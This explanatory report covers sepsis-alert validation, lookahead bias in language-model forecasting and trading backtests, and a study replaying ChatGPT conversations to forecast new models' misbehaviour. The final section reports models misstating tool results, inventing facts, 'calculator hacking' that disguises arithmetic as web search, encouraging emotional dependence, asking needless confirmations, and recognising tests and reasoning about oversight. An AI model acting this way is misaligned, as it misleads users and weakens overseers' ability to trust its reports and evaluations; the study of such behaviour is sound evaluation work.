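The estimate depends heavily on a few people. One more death among the 20 treated patients with normal blood pressure would raise it to 15%. If doctors had treated only one of those 100 patients, that person's outcome would have counted 100 times. If they had treated none, the weight would be one divided by zero, and there would be no outcomes to weight. An analyst could predict the missing outcomes from similar patients, but the prediction would rest on an assumption about a treatment that none of the 100 received.

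Reweighting depends on the same two conditions as judging the small lender's refused applicants. One is that every kind of patient had some chance of each action, and hospital records often don't meet it. Doctors almost never withhold antibiotics from someone in septic shock, when blood pressure has fallen dangerously low, so past records can't show what would happen if a rule told them to wait. Records from before a hospital installed an alert contain no cases of staff responding to it, so reweighting them can't measure whether the alert will change what doctors do. Reweighting can still help to compare treatments that doctors already give.

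### The revised Epic model

Epic released a second version of its model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 patient visits after four health systems had started using it:

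| Health system | AUC | AUC before doctors suspected sepsis | Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

The first version's AUC on the same visits ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Version 2 loses little accuracy when the test counts only predictions made before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis, so it seems to have largely fixed the timing problem. This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to the outside results. But a hospital can't copy another hospital's threshold, since Michigan would catch far fewer cases with Emory's threshold of 37. The test also left out patients who met the sepsis definition within an hour of arriving and before a blood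 count was available, which removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

The alerts were live, so they may have affected the results. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case only if doctors order both antibiotics and a culture, which is a test for infection. An alert that prompts those orders can help to create the case it predicted. This bias is the opposite of the one in the example of 100 alerts. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small. However, staff saw only version 2's alerts during the study, so any effect would favour version 2 in the comparison. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. That dependence would also make it harder for the hospitals to switch a model off after a sudden change, unless they had another way to screen patients.

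Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals near Boston, tested version 2 in shadow running, with the alerts hidden from staff. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) scored the results in two ways. The usual method takes the highest score from each hospital stay, or from the eight hours before sepsis if the patient developed it. This gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. The other method checks, hour by hour, whether patients with a recent high score developed sepsis in the next eight hours. This gave an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one.

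The usual method overstates the model's accuracy because it ignores false alarms that a sepsis patient triggered days earlier. Most patients without sepsis also went home within hours, so they had little time to trigger a false alarm. The gap varies, though. Wong and colleagues scored individual predictions at their four health systems and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. Tufts had also not adjusted the model to its own patients.

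### Trials of alerts

A randomised trial avoids the problem of prevented cases because it compares groups of patients instead of checking each alert. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) reviews two such trials. In one, with 598 emergency patients, an alert combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the typical wait for antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients in the alert group also spent a median of 24.1 out of 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care. In the other trial, at a Thai hospital, the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60% to 68%, though the typical wait fell by only four minutes.

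Studies with weaker designs report larger reductions in deaths. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* describes a before-and-after study in which the death rate among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points after a hospital introduced an alert. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alert systems of various kinds.

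Results like these can mislead if alerts cause doctors to diagnose more mild cases. If 15 of 100 sepsis patients die, and alerts add 20 mild cases with no deaths, the death rate falls from 15% to 12.5% even though the alerts saved no one. The randomised trials are good evidence that alerts can speed up treatment, but the evidence that they save lives is less certain. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) found that only 3 of 11 studies had measured what happened to patients in practice.

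### US rules for models that change in use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews a medical device before it goes on sale, which is inconvenient for companies that want to keep retraining a model. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a company submit its planned changes in advance and, if the FDA authorises the plan, make them without a new submission each time.

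The FDA's 2024 version of the guidance divides the plan into three parts, in which the company describes each change, explains how it will develop, test and introduce it, and assesses the benefits and risks. For a sepsis model, a plan might allow retraining every six months, provided that the new version catches at least as many cases on recent records without producing more alerts. Those records would come from hospitals that were already acting on the alerts, so the company would still have to allow for cases that the alerts had helped prevent. The guidance is not binding, and a plan for specific changes is little help in an unforeseen emergency.

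It is also unclear which sepsis tools the FDA will treat as devices. The agency revised its guidance on *Clinical Decision Support Software* in January 2026. CITI Program, a training provider, lists sepsis alerts among the time-critical alarms that still count as devices. But *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, a legal analysis from JD Supra, notes that the FDA no longer discusses a decision's urgency as a factor, which allows more software to avoid device rules.

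Monitoring after a device goes on sale is less developed. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to monitor devices that use generative AI, and in October *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the agency has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices but has no central system to track how they perform in hospitals. It also reports a new contract to build one. For models that prompt treatment, such a system would need to record what staff did after each alert as well as whether the patient became ill.

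## Language models tested on past events

A researcher can test how a weather or sepsis model would have done in 2020 by training it only on data through 2019. Retraining a large language model for every forecast date would cost too much, so researchers usually ask the finished model about past events and tell it to ignore everything that happened after the forecast date. But developers train these models on a large part of the public internet, which may include the outcomes.

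On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million US government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) asked Meta's Llama-3.3-70B whether Kodak's shares went up or down on 29 July, giving it the company's name, its stock market code and the date, but no news. The model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. Because it answers correctly even without the news, a correct forecast in a backtest that includes the loan announcement is little evidence that it can judge news.

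FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, compares backtesting language models to backtesting human traders in *Backtesting with LLMs*. Investment firms don't backtest people, because nobody can say what they would have done in early 2016 without knowing about Brexit.

### Four kinds of leak

Memory from training is the hardest leak to remove, and a model may remember events from after its stated training cutoff. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when President Biden met President Xi that year. It replied that there was no record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The model may have guessed, since newspapers in October were already discussing a November visit. But developers also keep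 adjusting models after the main training. Llama 2's main training data end in September 2022, but its later tuning data run to July 2023. The release date is a safer limit if the developer doesn't change the model or its built-in instructions afterwards.

A forecasting system that searches the web can also find the answer there. Researchers try to prevent this by restricting the search to pages from before the forecast date, but websites often update a page without changing its date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese group, with the dates limited to January to September 2024. One result, dated 14 January, mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize that the group won in October. Even when pages are dated correctly, the way a search engine ranks them can reveal later events. A search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 returned an article on how the Electoral College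 works, which has little connection to that date apart from the attack on the US Capitol in 2021.

FutureSearch avoids the problem by saving 10,000 to 20,000 web pages for each question before the outcome is known. Its forecasting agents later search only those pages. This works well, but only for questions that somebody thought of at the time.

The choice of questions can also reveal their answers. Suppose a researcher in 2025 includes the old question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" because its answer is known. The Queen would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question was settled by 2025, the answer must be "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, revealed their answers in this way.

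Questions written afterwards from news reports have a related fault, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset asks whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have asked in October. Simple classifiers could answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in this dataset correctly by using such patterns. Including only questions whose possible answers could all have been confirmed by the test date prevents the first fault but not this one.

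The remaining leak comes from the data researchers give the model, which may include later revisions. Enron restated its earnings for 1998 to 2001 after its collapse, and many databases no longer hold the original figures. The revised hospital counts caused the same problem in the backtest of Google's AI-written COVID-19 forecasts. Guan and Chen (2026), in *Leakage-Aware Benchmarking of LLM Forecasting*, dealt with it by giving their model an archived daily estimate of the current month's inflation, because the official figure would not have been out yet. Even with such inputs, the model may remember the official figure from training.

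### Forecasts that nobody could have made

One way to detect whether a model is relying on memory of later events is to look for details in its forecasts that nobody could have known at the time. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) gave Llama 2 the start of 1,000 earnings calls from September to November 2019, in which managers discussed their company's results with investors. They asked it to predict each company's risks for 2020 using only information available up to the call. The term "COVID-19" did not exist yet, but it appeared in 6.8% of the answers, compared with 12.2% when the model was not told to ignore later information. The instruction therefore reduced these obvious leaks by less than half.

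Other leaks were harder to spot, because a single prediction of supply-chain trouble in 2020 would look like good judgement. The words "pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 8.0% of the predictions for 2020. When Sarkar and Vafa repeated the exercise with calls from 2018 and risks for 2019, the share was 2.2%. Adding "supply chain" to the list raised the shares to 26.6% for 2020 and 19.7% for 2019.

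Sarkar and Vafa also prompted the model with biographies of the two main candidates in 732 races for the US House of Representatives. In races decided by between 0.5% and 2% of the vote, it picked the winner 70% to 80% of the time, although political scientists often treat such close races as coin tosses. This is a little weaker as evidence of leakage than the appearance of "COVID-19", because close races might be partly predictable. Both tests can detect leakage, but a model that passes them may still have memorized other events.

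### Lookahead propensity

Gao and colleagues developed a test that measures memory case by case. As with Kodak, they ask whether a company's shares rose or fell on a date, and allow the answers "up", "down" and "unknown". They then read off the model's probability for each answer:

**lookahead propensity = probability of "up" + probability of "down"**

A value near 1 means that the model commits to an answer when given only the name and date. Gao and colleagues calculated this value for 91,357 news headlines from 2012 to 2023. It was at least 0.95 for about 23% of them and close to zero for about 42%. For 2024, after the model's stated cutoff, the highest value in 7,806 queries was below 0.0001.

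To see whether memory affected forecasts, Gao and colleagues had the model rate each headline as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price. They then compared the ratings with the next day's returns:

**effect of one step in the rating = 0.141% + 0.162% × lookahead propensity**

Returns were 0.141 percentage points higher for good headlines than for neutral ones when the propensity was 0, and 0.303 points higher when it was 1. The ratings were therefore about twice as informative on days that the model seemed to remember.

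Memory is a likely reason for the link between propensity and accuracy, but heavy news coverage may be another. The model remembers days with heavy coverage best, and headlines may matter more for prices on those days whether or not the model remembers them. Gao and colleagues tried to rule this out by repeating the analysis for 2024, and found that the link was no longer statistically significant. But the propensity was almost exactly zero throughout 2024, so the analysis could hardly have detected a link.

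In 2024, a one-step higher rating was associated with a return 0.436 points higher, about twice the average of 0.21 points in the earlier years. The model can therefore extract real information from headlines. Someone who compared only the averages for the two periods would have concluded that there was no leakage.

### Fake dates

In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), two economists at the Bank of Russia, test language models for memory of past outcomes by changing the date in the question. They tell a model that today is 15 May 2005 and that the US central bank's interest rate is 3.0%, growth is 3.6% and inflation is 3.5%. They ask for the interest rate a year later and forbid the use of any knowledge from after May 2002. They then repeat the question with the same figures and restriction, but give the date as 15 February 2030. A model that followed the restriction should make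 about the same forecasts in both cases.

The test used 100 forecasts of interest rates, inflation and growth for each version at 80 dates between 2005 and 2025. All three models, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, failed on all three measures. The differences were largest around the financial crisis of 2007–09 and the pandemic in 2020. Given the figures from November 2008, the models predicted lower growth, inflation and interest rates for the real date than for 2030. Given the figures from May 2021, they predicted higher growth for the real date, because they assumed the economy was recovering from COVID-19. Backtests of these models are therefore least reliable in the periods that are most useful for testing how they handle a regime change.

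The models' explanations did not reliably show what information they had used. DeepSeek-V3.1 often predicted a recession from the November 2008 figures with reasoning that looked sensible and mentioned no real event. But when given the same figures dated 2030, it treated rising inflation as the bigger danger.

A failure on this test doesn't prove a model used the outcome. The forbidden period includes the three years before the forecast date, and most of the events the models mentioned came from those years. A real forecaster in 2008 would have known about them too. Eliseev and Seleznev therefore ran a second version, which forbids only knowledge from after the forecast date, and the models failed that as well. In one clear case, Qwen3 had the figures from August 2008 and justified its inflation forecast for a year later by citing the fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

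The second version can also detect what Eliseev and Seleznev call context bias. A model asked about May 2021 has read thousands of articles about the months before it, while a model in live use has read little or nothing about the months before its forecast, because they came after its training. Context bias makes a backtest too optimistic even if the model uses no facts from after the forecast date, though giving the live model recent news can reduce the gap.

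The models might also just treat 2030 as an unusual year. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev varied the date between 2025 and 2035 while keeping the economic figures the same. In most cases the forecasts changed much less than they did between the real and fake dates. The exceptions included some of Qwen3's forecasts based on figures from February 2025.

### Adjusting a score for leakage

The simplest way to check whether a model has memorised answers is to compare its scores on questions settled before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this comparison can suggest leakage where there is none. They scored five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did better on the older half of the questions, by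 up to 0.061 on the Brier score, probably because a model's knowledge goes out of date. A model trained on data up to January has more relevant knowledge for questions about March than for questions about September.

A backtest score therefore mixes skill, recent knowledge and leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate the three, however many questions the test includes. They also work out which questions leakage affects most. Suppose leaked information moves a forecast by a fraction w of the distance from the honest forecast to the true outcome. The error that remains is 1 − w times the honest error, and squaring it gives:

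**reduction in squared error = honest squared error × w × (2 − w)**

The table applies this to two events that happened, with w = 0.5:

| Honest forecast | Squared error | Forecast with leak | Squared error with leak | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 95% | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 65% | 0.1225 | 0.3675 |

In both rows, half of the leaked information removes three quarters of the squared error, so even vague memories can distort a backtest. The reduction is 49 times as large for the surprising event. Regime changes produce many surprises, which fits the large differences that Eliseev and Seleznev found around 2008 and 2020.

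One way to estimate the size of a leak is to look for a sudden change in the model's scores at its cutoff, because its knowledge goes out of date gradually but its memory of outcomes should stop there. Another is to compare the model with a second one that cannot have memorised any of the answers. Suppose the first model scores 0.06 better on questions from before its cutoff than on later ones, and the second model scores 0.04 better on the same earlier questions than on the later ones. The estimated leak is 0.02, which the researcher subtracts from the first model's score on the earlier questions.

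This works only if the second model's knowledge goes out of date in the same way as the first's. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage when they compared Qwen3.5 with GPT-5, which they had chosen as a close match. When they used the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, the leakage estimate rose to 0.055.

Researchers checked their methods by planting outcomes in a model's training data. They trained two copies of the model on news-style articles about 988 forecasting questions. The articles were the same except that one copy's versions stated the outcomes. One article per question improved that copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 per question improved it by 0.063. The score did not improve on questions with no planted articles.

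Five leading models that had looked suspicious on the simple check showed no significant leakage at the dates tested. GPT-5.5 did show a sudden change of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff when compared with live forecasts by earlier GPT-5 models. However, only 60 questions came from before the cutoff, and a comparison with other companies' models gave a smaller estimate that was not statistically significant. The tests could also have missed small leaks, because they could reliably detect only leaks of at least about 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the model.

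### What the remedies cost

Hiding names and dates may not stop a model from recognising a past case. When Sarkar and Vafa removed company names from 100 earnings calls, GPT-4 still identified 70% of the companies. Removing product names as well reduced this to 61%. In a separate test with years and months removed, the model's guesses of the year correlated with the true year at 0.79. Hiding more would also remove information that a model needs to make a forecast without remembering the outcome. For example, "slow and steady" means something different for a factory than for a technology company.

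A more thorough remedy is to train a model only on text from before the forecast date. The developers must also choose the text without hindsight. An archive of news about companies that still exist would leave out the ones that failed, so it would teach the model that small companies do better than they really do.

The main drawback of date-limited models is their lower quality. Gao and colleagues mention one with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), while the Llama model they tested has 70 billion. Eliseev and Seleznev describe date-limited models as several orders of magnitude smaller than modern ones. A small model's record in 2008 is weak evidence of how a leading model would have done. Even a large model trained only on old text would differ from the one a company wants to use today.

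Testing only on events after the training cutoff lets researchers evaluate the model that people want to use, but it leaves only a short period to test on. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff in case the training data includes later information. FutureSearch can usually backtest over only a few months, because testing on events from a year ago or more would mean using much worse, older models.

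Even several years of monthly forecasts may not be enough to show whether a model can predict outcomes. Guan and Chen had a language model rank seven types of US shares each month from April 2023 to March 2026, using only inputs available at the time. The typical monthly correlation between its ranking and the actual ranking was 0.15, but with 36 months of data, the average correlation was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A simple method that looked for similar past months, without a language model, had about the same typical correlation.

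### Trading agents after the cutoff

Trading agents built on language models read news and prices and decide what to buy and sell. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five of them with GPT-4o, whose stated training cutoff is October 2023. They compared a period before the cutoff, April to September 2021, with one after it, July to December 2024, because the market rose by about 13% or 14% in each. In the later period, the agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower and their Sharpe ratios 51% to 62% lower.

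Li and colleagues say that the returns fell to a "statistical zero", but by their own figures the agents kept between 28% and 50% of their earlier returns. The two periods were also alike only in how much the market rose. Different shares led the rise in each period, so an agent's method may have suited one better than the other.

Two further experiments by Li and colleagues make memory a more likely cause. In the first, they tested three language models on FinLeak-Bench, a set of 2,000 questions they wrote about markets in 2022 and early 2023, such as a share's closing price on a given day. Average scores for the four types of question ranged from 85% to 93%. In the second, they altered the agents' inputs, for example by removing earnings reports or replacing prices with random ones, and 69% to 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same. This is weaker evidence of memory, because an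 agent that always expects Nvidia to rise would also make the same prediction after the changes. Repeating the second experiment with events from after the training cutoff would have helped to distinguish such a habit from memory.

Benhenda (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Bench*, made a similar comparison with simpler strategies alongside the agents. All of them traded five large technology shares for six months in 2021 and six months in 2024. The table shows how many percentage points each strategy earned above the return from buying the five shares and holding them:

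| Strategy | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Large, trained up to January 2020 | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Buying recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Random trades | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

The three ordinary language models did much worse in 2024, as expected if they had relied on memory. But random trading, which uses no memory, also did 10 points worse. The language models' decline was 5 to 11 points larger than that of random trading, and 13 to 20 points larger than that of buying recent winners. The estimated effect of memory therefore depends heavily on the comparison, as it did when Zhang and Stadie swapped GPT-5 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

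Pitinf-Large is a commercial date-limited model, and both periods came after its cutoff. Its steady result is encouraging, but Benhenda tested only five shares, and six months is too short to measure a trading strategy's skill with any precision. DeepSeek 3.2's cutoff is July 2024, so its training data may include the first month of the later period.

### Clean data or many regimes

*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 published studies for six things: when information became available, what the model might remember, how the researchers chose the assets, trading costs, how they chose the settings, and whether they covered different market regimes. No study fully documented any of the first five. Of the 16 studies where the model's memory was relevant, 11 did not address it.

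In some studies, hindsight came from the researchers' choices rather than from the model. FinCon, one of the agents that Li and colleagues tested, traded only shares with more than 800 news articles across its training and test periods, but nobody could have counted the test-period articles in advance. FinMem's developers chose the risk setting that gave the highest return in the test period, which is another case of picking the best of many backtests. Results also depend on trading costs, which reduced the Sharpe ratio from 0.43 to 0.22 in a reproduction of a third agent, TradingAgents.

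The 18 studies are not a random sample, and the review assesses what they report, not whether their results are right. The review is also inconsistent about how many studies give separate results for at least two market regimes, with four in the text but six in the table. On either count, most of the 14 relevant studies did not meet this low standard. Of the ten that used real market prices and gave full dates, eight had no continuous test as long as a year.

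Xu and colleagues also describe a dilemma that better reporting can't remove. A model can't remember events after its training cutoff, but tests on those events cover only the market conditions since then. Tests on earlier periods cover more conditions, but the model may remember what happened. A model with a cutoff in December 2025 had at most a year of clean data by December 2026, which excludes the market breaks of August 2007, the 2008 crisis and March 2020. If such breaks come about once every ten years, a year of data has about a one-in-ten chance of including one. The developer will have replaced the model many times before ten years of clean data accumulate.

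A firm could instead judge its method of building agents by testing each new model live and combining the records. Over ten years, this would probably cover several market regimes. But a different model would have traded in each one, so a bad year could be due to the market or to that year's model. Date-limited models avoid this problem, but they are weaker.

Contaminated tests can still help a firm rule out bad agents. Memory of past events usually helps a model, so if an agent loses heavily in a backtest of March 2020, the firm would have good reason to reject it. The firm learns little if the agent makes money, because the profit may have come from memory.

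### Live forecasting tests

A live test asks about events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't remember the outcomes. ForecastBench is a public benchmark that collects language models' forecasts and scores them once the outcomes are known. Its archive contains 1,646 yes-or-no questions, settled between mid-2024 and the third quarter of 2026, from prediction websites such as Metaculus and Polymarket. For each question, it also includes a forecast that the website's users made before the outcome was known.

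Zhang and Stadie use those forecasts to compare a model with people:

**score = squared error of the crowd − squared error of the model**

If the crowd gives an event a 70% chance, the model gives it 80% and it happens, the score is the crowd's squared error minus the model's, or 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.05. A model that copied the crowd would score zero and appear to match human forecasters. Copying is easy for a model that can search the web, and one that can't may still have been trained on old forecasts for long-running questions. Comparisons with human forecasters are therefore more convincing when the model had no access to the human forecasts.

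A model can also top a live ranking by luck. Suppose 100 questions all depend on the outcome of a toss-up election. A model that answers 50% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins. A model that answers as if one candidate were certain to win gets either a perfect 0 or the worst score, 1. Its expected score of 0.5 is worse, but it beats the first model half the time. If several developers enter models of the second kind that favor different candidates, one of those models will probably rank first.

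Live trading tests have also begun, but they are short and leave out many costs. According to Xu and colleagues, LiveTradeBench gives agents new market data as they arrive but ignores fees and the gap between buying and selling prices. Agent Market Arena compared agents on two shares and two cryptocurrencies in August and September 2025. Models can't have memorized the results of live trading, but two months is much too short to cover a change of market regime.

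AI systems have done well in some live comparisons with people. One example is Google's disease forecasts in the 2025–26 season, but a language model wrote the programs that made those forecasts, so the result doesn't show how well the model itself would predict the future.

FutureSearch reports a live result that depends more directly on such judgements. On 5 August 2025 its agents forecast the revenue, profit margins and payouts of every company in the S&P 500. FutureSearch used these forecasts to build a paper portfolio, buying the shares that looked cheapest and selling short those that looked most expensive. By May 2026 the portfolio had returned 26.6% with a Sharpe ratio of 3.1, while the index had returned 16.9%.

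Over nine months, a portfolio chosen without skill would have a measured Sharpe ratio between about -1.2 and 1.2 two thirds of the time, so 3.1 is a strong result. But it comes from one portfolio run by the company that sells the forecasts, and nobody has shown that an investor could have made the trades at those prices. It also measures share price movements rather than the accuracy of the forecasts. The forecasts extend to 2030 and 2035, so most of the outcomes they predict are still years away.

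## Replaying past conversations to test a new model

A company that releases a chatbot can measure within days how often it misbehaves, but would rather know beforehand. One way to find out is to replay old conversations by having the new model answer messages that users sent to the previous one. Past outcomes in the new model's training data are less of a problem here than in a forecasting test, because researchers score the model's new replies rather than its predictions of events that the data may already cover.

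Researchers at OpenAI described the method in December 2025 and called it "production evaluations". In June 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reported a larger test on the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

### How a replay works

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 for a rental contract, received one, and then asked for a shorter version. The researchers keep the conversation through that second request, delete the rest, and have GPT-5.4 write the next reply. Another language model grades the new reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or claiming to have finished a task when it hasn't. If 20 out of 100,000 new replies show a particular kind of misbehaviour, the forecast for that kind is 20 per 100,000.

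After the release, the researchers run the same grader on real replies and compare the two rates. Mistakes by the grader tend to affect both, so a close match doesn't prove that either rate is right.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, from users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. The researchers removed identifying details. They also left out business accounts, OpenAI's coding tool Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so the results apply mainly to ordinary chats.

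### Forecast rates and actual rates

The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 13 | 11 | 32 |
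| Presenting invented facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The replay correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. It also predicted that GPT-5.4 would invent facts half as often, but that rate went up.

Across all 20 faults and three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easier to reach here because some faults are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

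The replay came closer than this no-change assumption for 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score was no better. Williams and colleagues point out that it came closer for 8 of the 11 faults whose rate had changed by at least half. It did so for only three of the other nine. But nobody knows in advance which rates will change, and a no-change forecast is bound to do badly on cases chosen because they changed. This problem, known as the forecaster's dilemma, also complicates tests of weather models on extremes.

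The replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes in disallowed content over three releases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where the prompts had produced no bad replies from any model and so predicted no change.

Only part of this test was prospective. The researchers recorded forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the replay software and recorded new forecasts on 20 April, a day before they first looked at the results. The March forecasts beat the Challenging Prompts for seven of nine faults, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. The difference was significant with the April forecasts, but only narrowly so once the researchers corrected an error that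 had weakened the Challenging Prompts' estimates.

### Calculator hacking

Replays can also reveal faults that nobody thought to look for. GPT-5.1 introduced one that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic with its browser tool while behaving as though it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues report that an automated review of replayed conversations would have found this before GPT-5.1's release. They ran the review after the release, and call the result limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common fault.

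The method then failed badly on the same fault, calculator hacking. It predicted that the behavior would almost disappear in GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 21 times the forecast. To find out why, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations, so that the users' messages came from the right period. Most of the largest errors remained. The likely cause was a difference between how the replay software and ChatGPT generated replies, which the researchers say they have since fixed. The next release will test the fix better than the data that revealed the problem.

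### Real conversations look less like a test

Most safety tests use invented scenarios, and a model that recognises one may behave better than it would with real users. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey of the evidence, warns that this can make test results misleading. OpenAI reports that awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

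Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to read records of its own behaviour and judge whether each came from a test or from real use. They also used a monitor to check how often GPT-5.2's written reasoning had discussed how others might be overseeing or grading it:

| Source | Judged to be a test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
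| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76% |
| Competition mathematics questions | 99.9% | 1.5% |

GPT-5.2 often identified tests by their format, such as exam-style questions. Some of the real conversations it misclassified as tests involved homework or users trying out the model.

This is strong evidence that replays look more natural than invented tests, but the comparison was easy because GPT-5.2 had also written the earlier replies in the conversations it continued. A new model continues conversations that an older model began, and it might notice that the earlier replies are not in its own style. The monitor also can't detect suspicions that the model doesn't write down.

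Replaying past conversations can't replace tests with invented scenarios, because developers use these partly to see what a model does in dangerous situations that seldom come up in ordinary chats.

### The user was answering the old model

Suppose the old model left the deposit out of a rental contract, and the user's next message was "You forgot the deposit." If the new model includes the deposit, that message no longer makes sense. Replaying the conversation is therefore a fair test of only the new model's next reply, because the record doesn't show how the user would have responded to it. Off-policy evaluation has much the same problem with treatments that doctors never gave. A fault that builds up over many replies, such as gradually encouraging a user's delusion, may not show up in a single reply.

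A language model could play the user and continue the conversation, but in early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

Even the new model's next reply follows earlier replies that the old model wrote. The researchers measured the effect by comparing GPT-5.4's replies in GPT-5.2's conversations with its replies in its own conversations. If the replay software had matched ChatGPT perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is reassuring for two models released about three months apart, but it is weak evidence of how large the error would be for a model that can do much more than the last one.

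### Tools and long tasks

A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests hundreds of times in one task. If the new model deletes a file that the old model kept, the recorded results of later steps no longer apply. The developer can't safely let an unreleased model act on live systems either, because it might cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. The imitator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only versions of online services. A judge, also a language model, saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all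 of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

But a response can look real without being what the tool would have returned. The judge and the imitator also used the same model, GPT-5.4, so the judge may miss errors that the imitator makes. The researchers used the method to forecast GPT-5.5's behaviour in these sessions but did not report its later rates for comparison.

Long tasks can also fail in ways that are hard to see in any single step. OpenAI paused internal use of one long-running model after such incidents, then built new tests from the failures it observed. It argues that tests should be as long as real tasks.

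### Users ask for different things

When a stronger model comes out, people give it harder work. Suppose the model misreports its work in 2% of long coding tasks and 0.1% of all other conversations. If long coding tasks make up 1% of conversations, the overall misreporting rate is 0.12%. If they grow to 10%, it rises to 0.29%, even though the model behaves the same way in each kind of conversation. Replaying last month's conversations would miss this increase because only 1% of them are long coding tasks.

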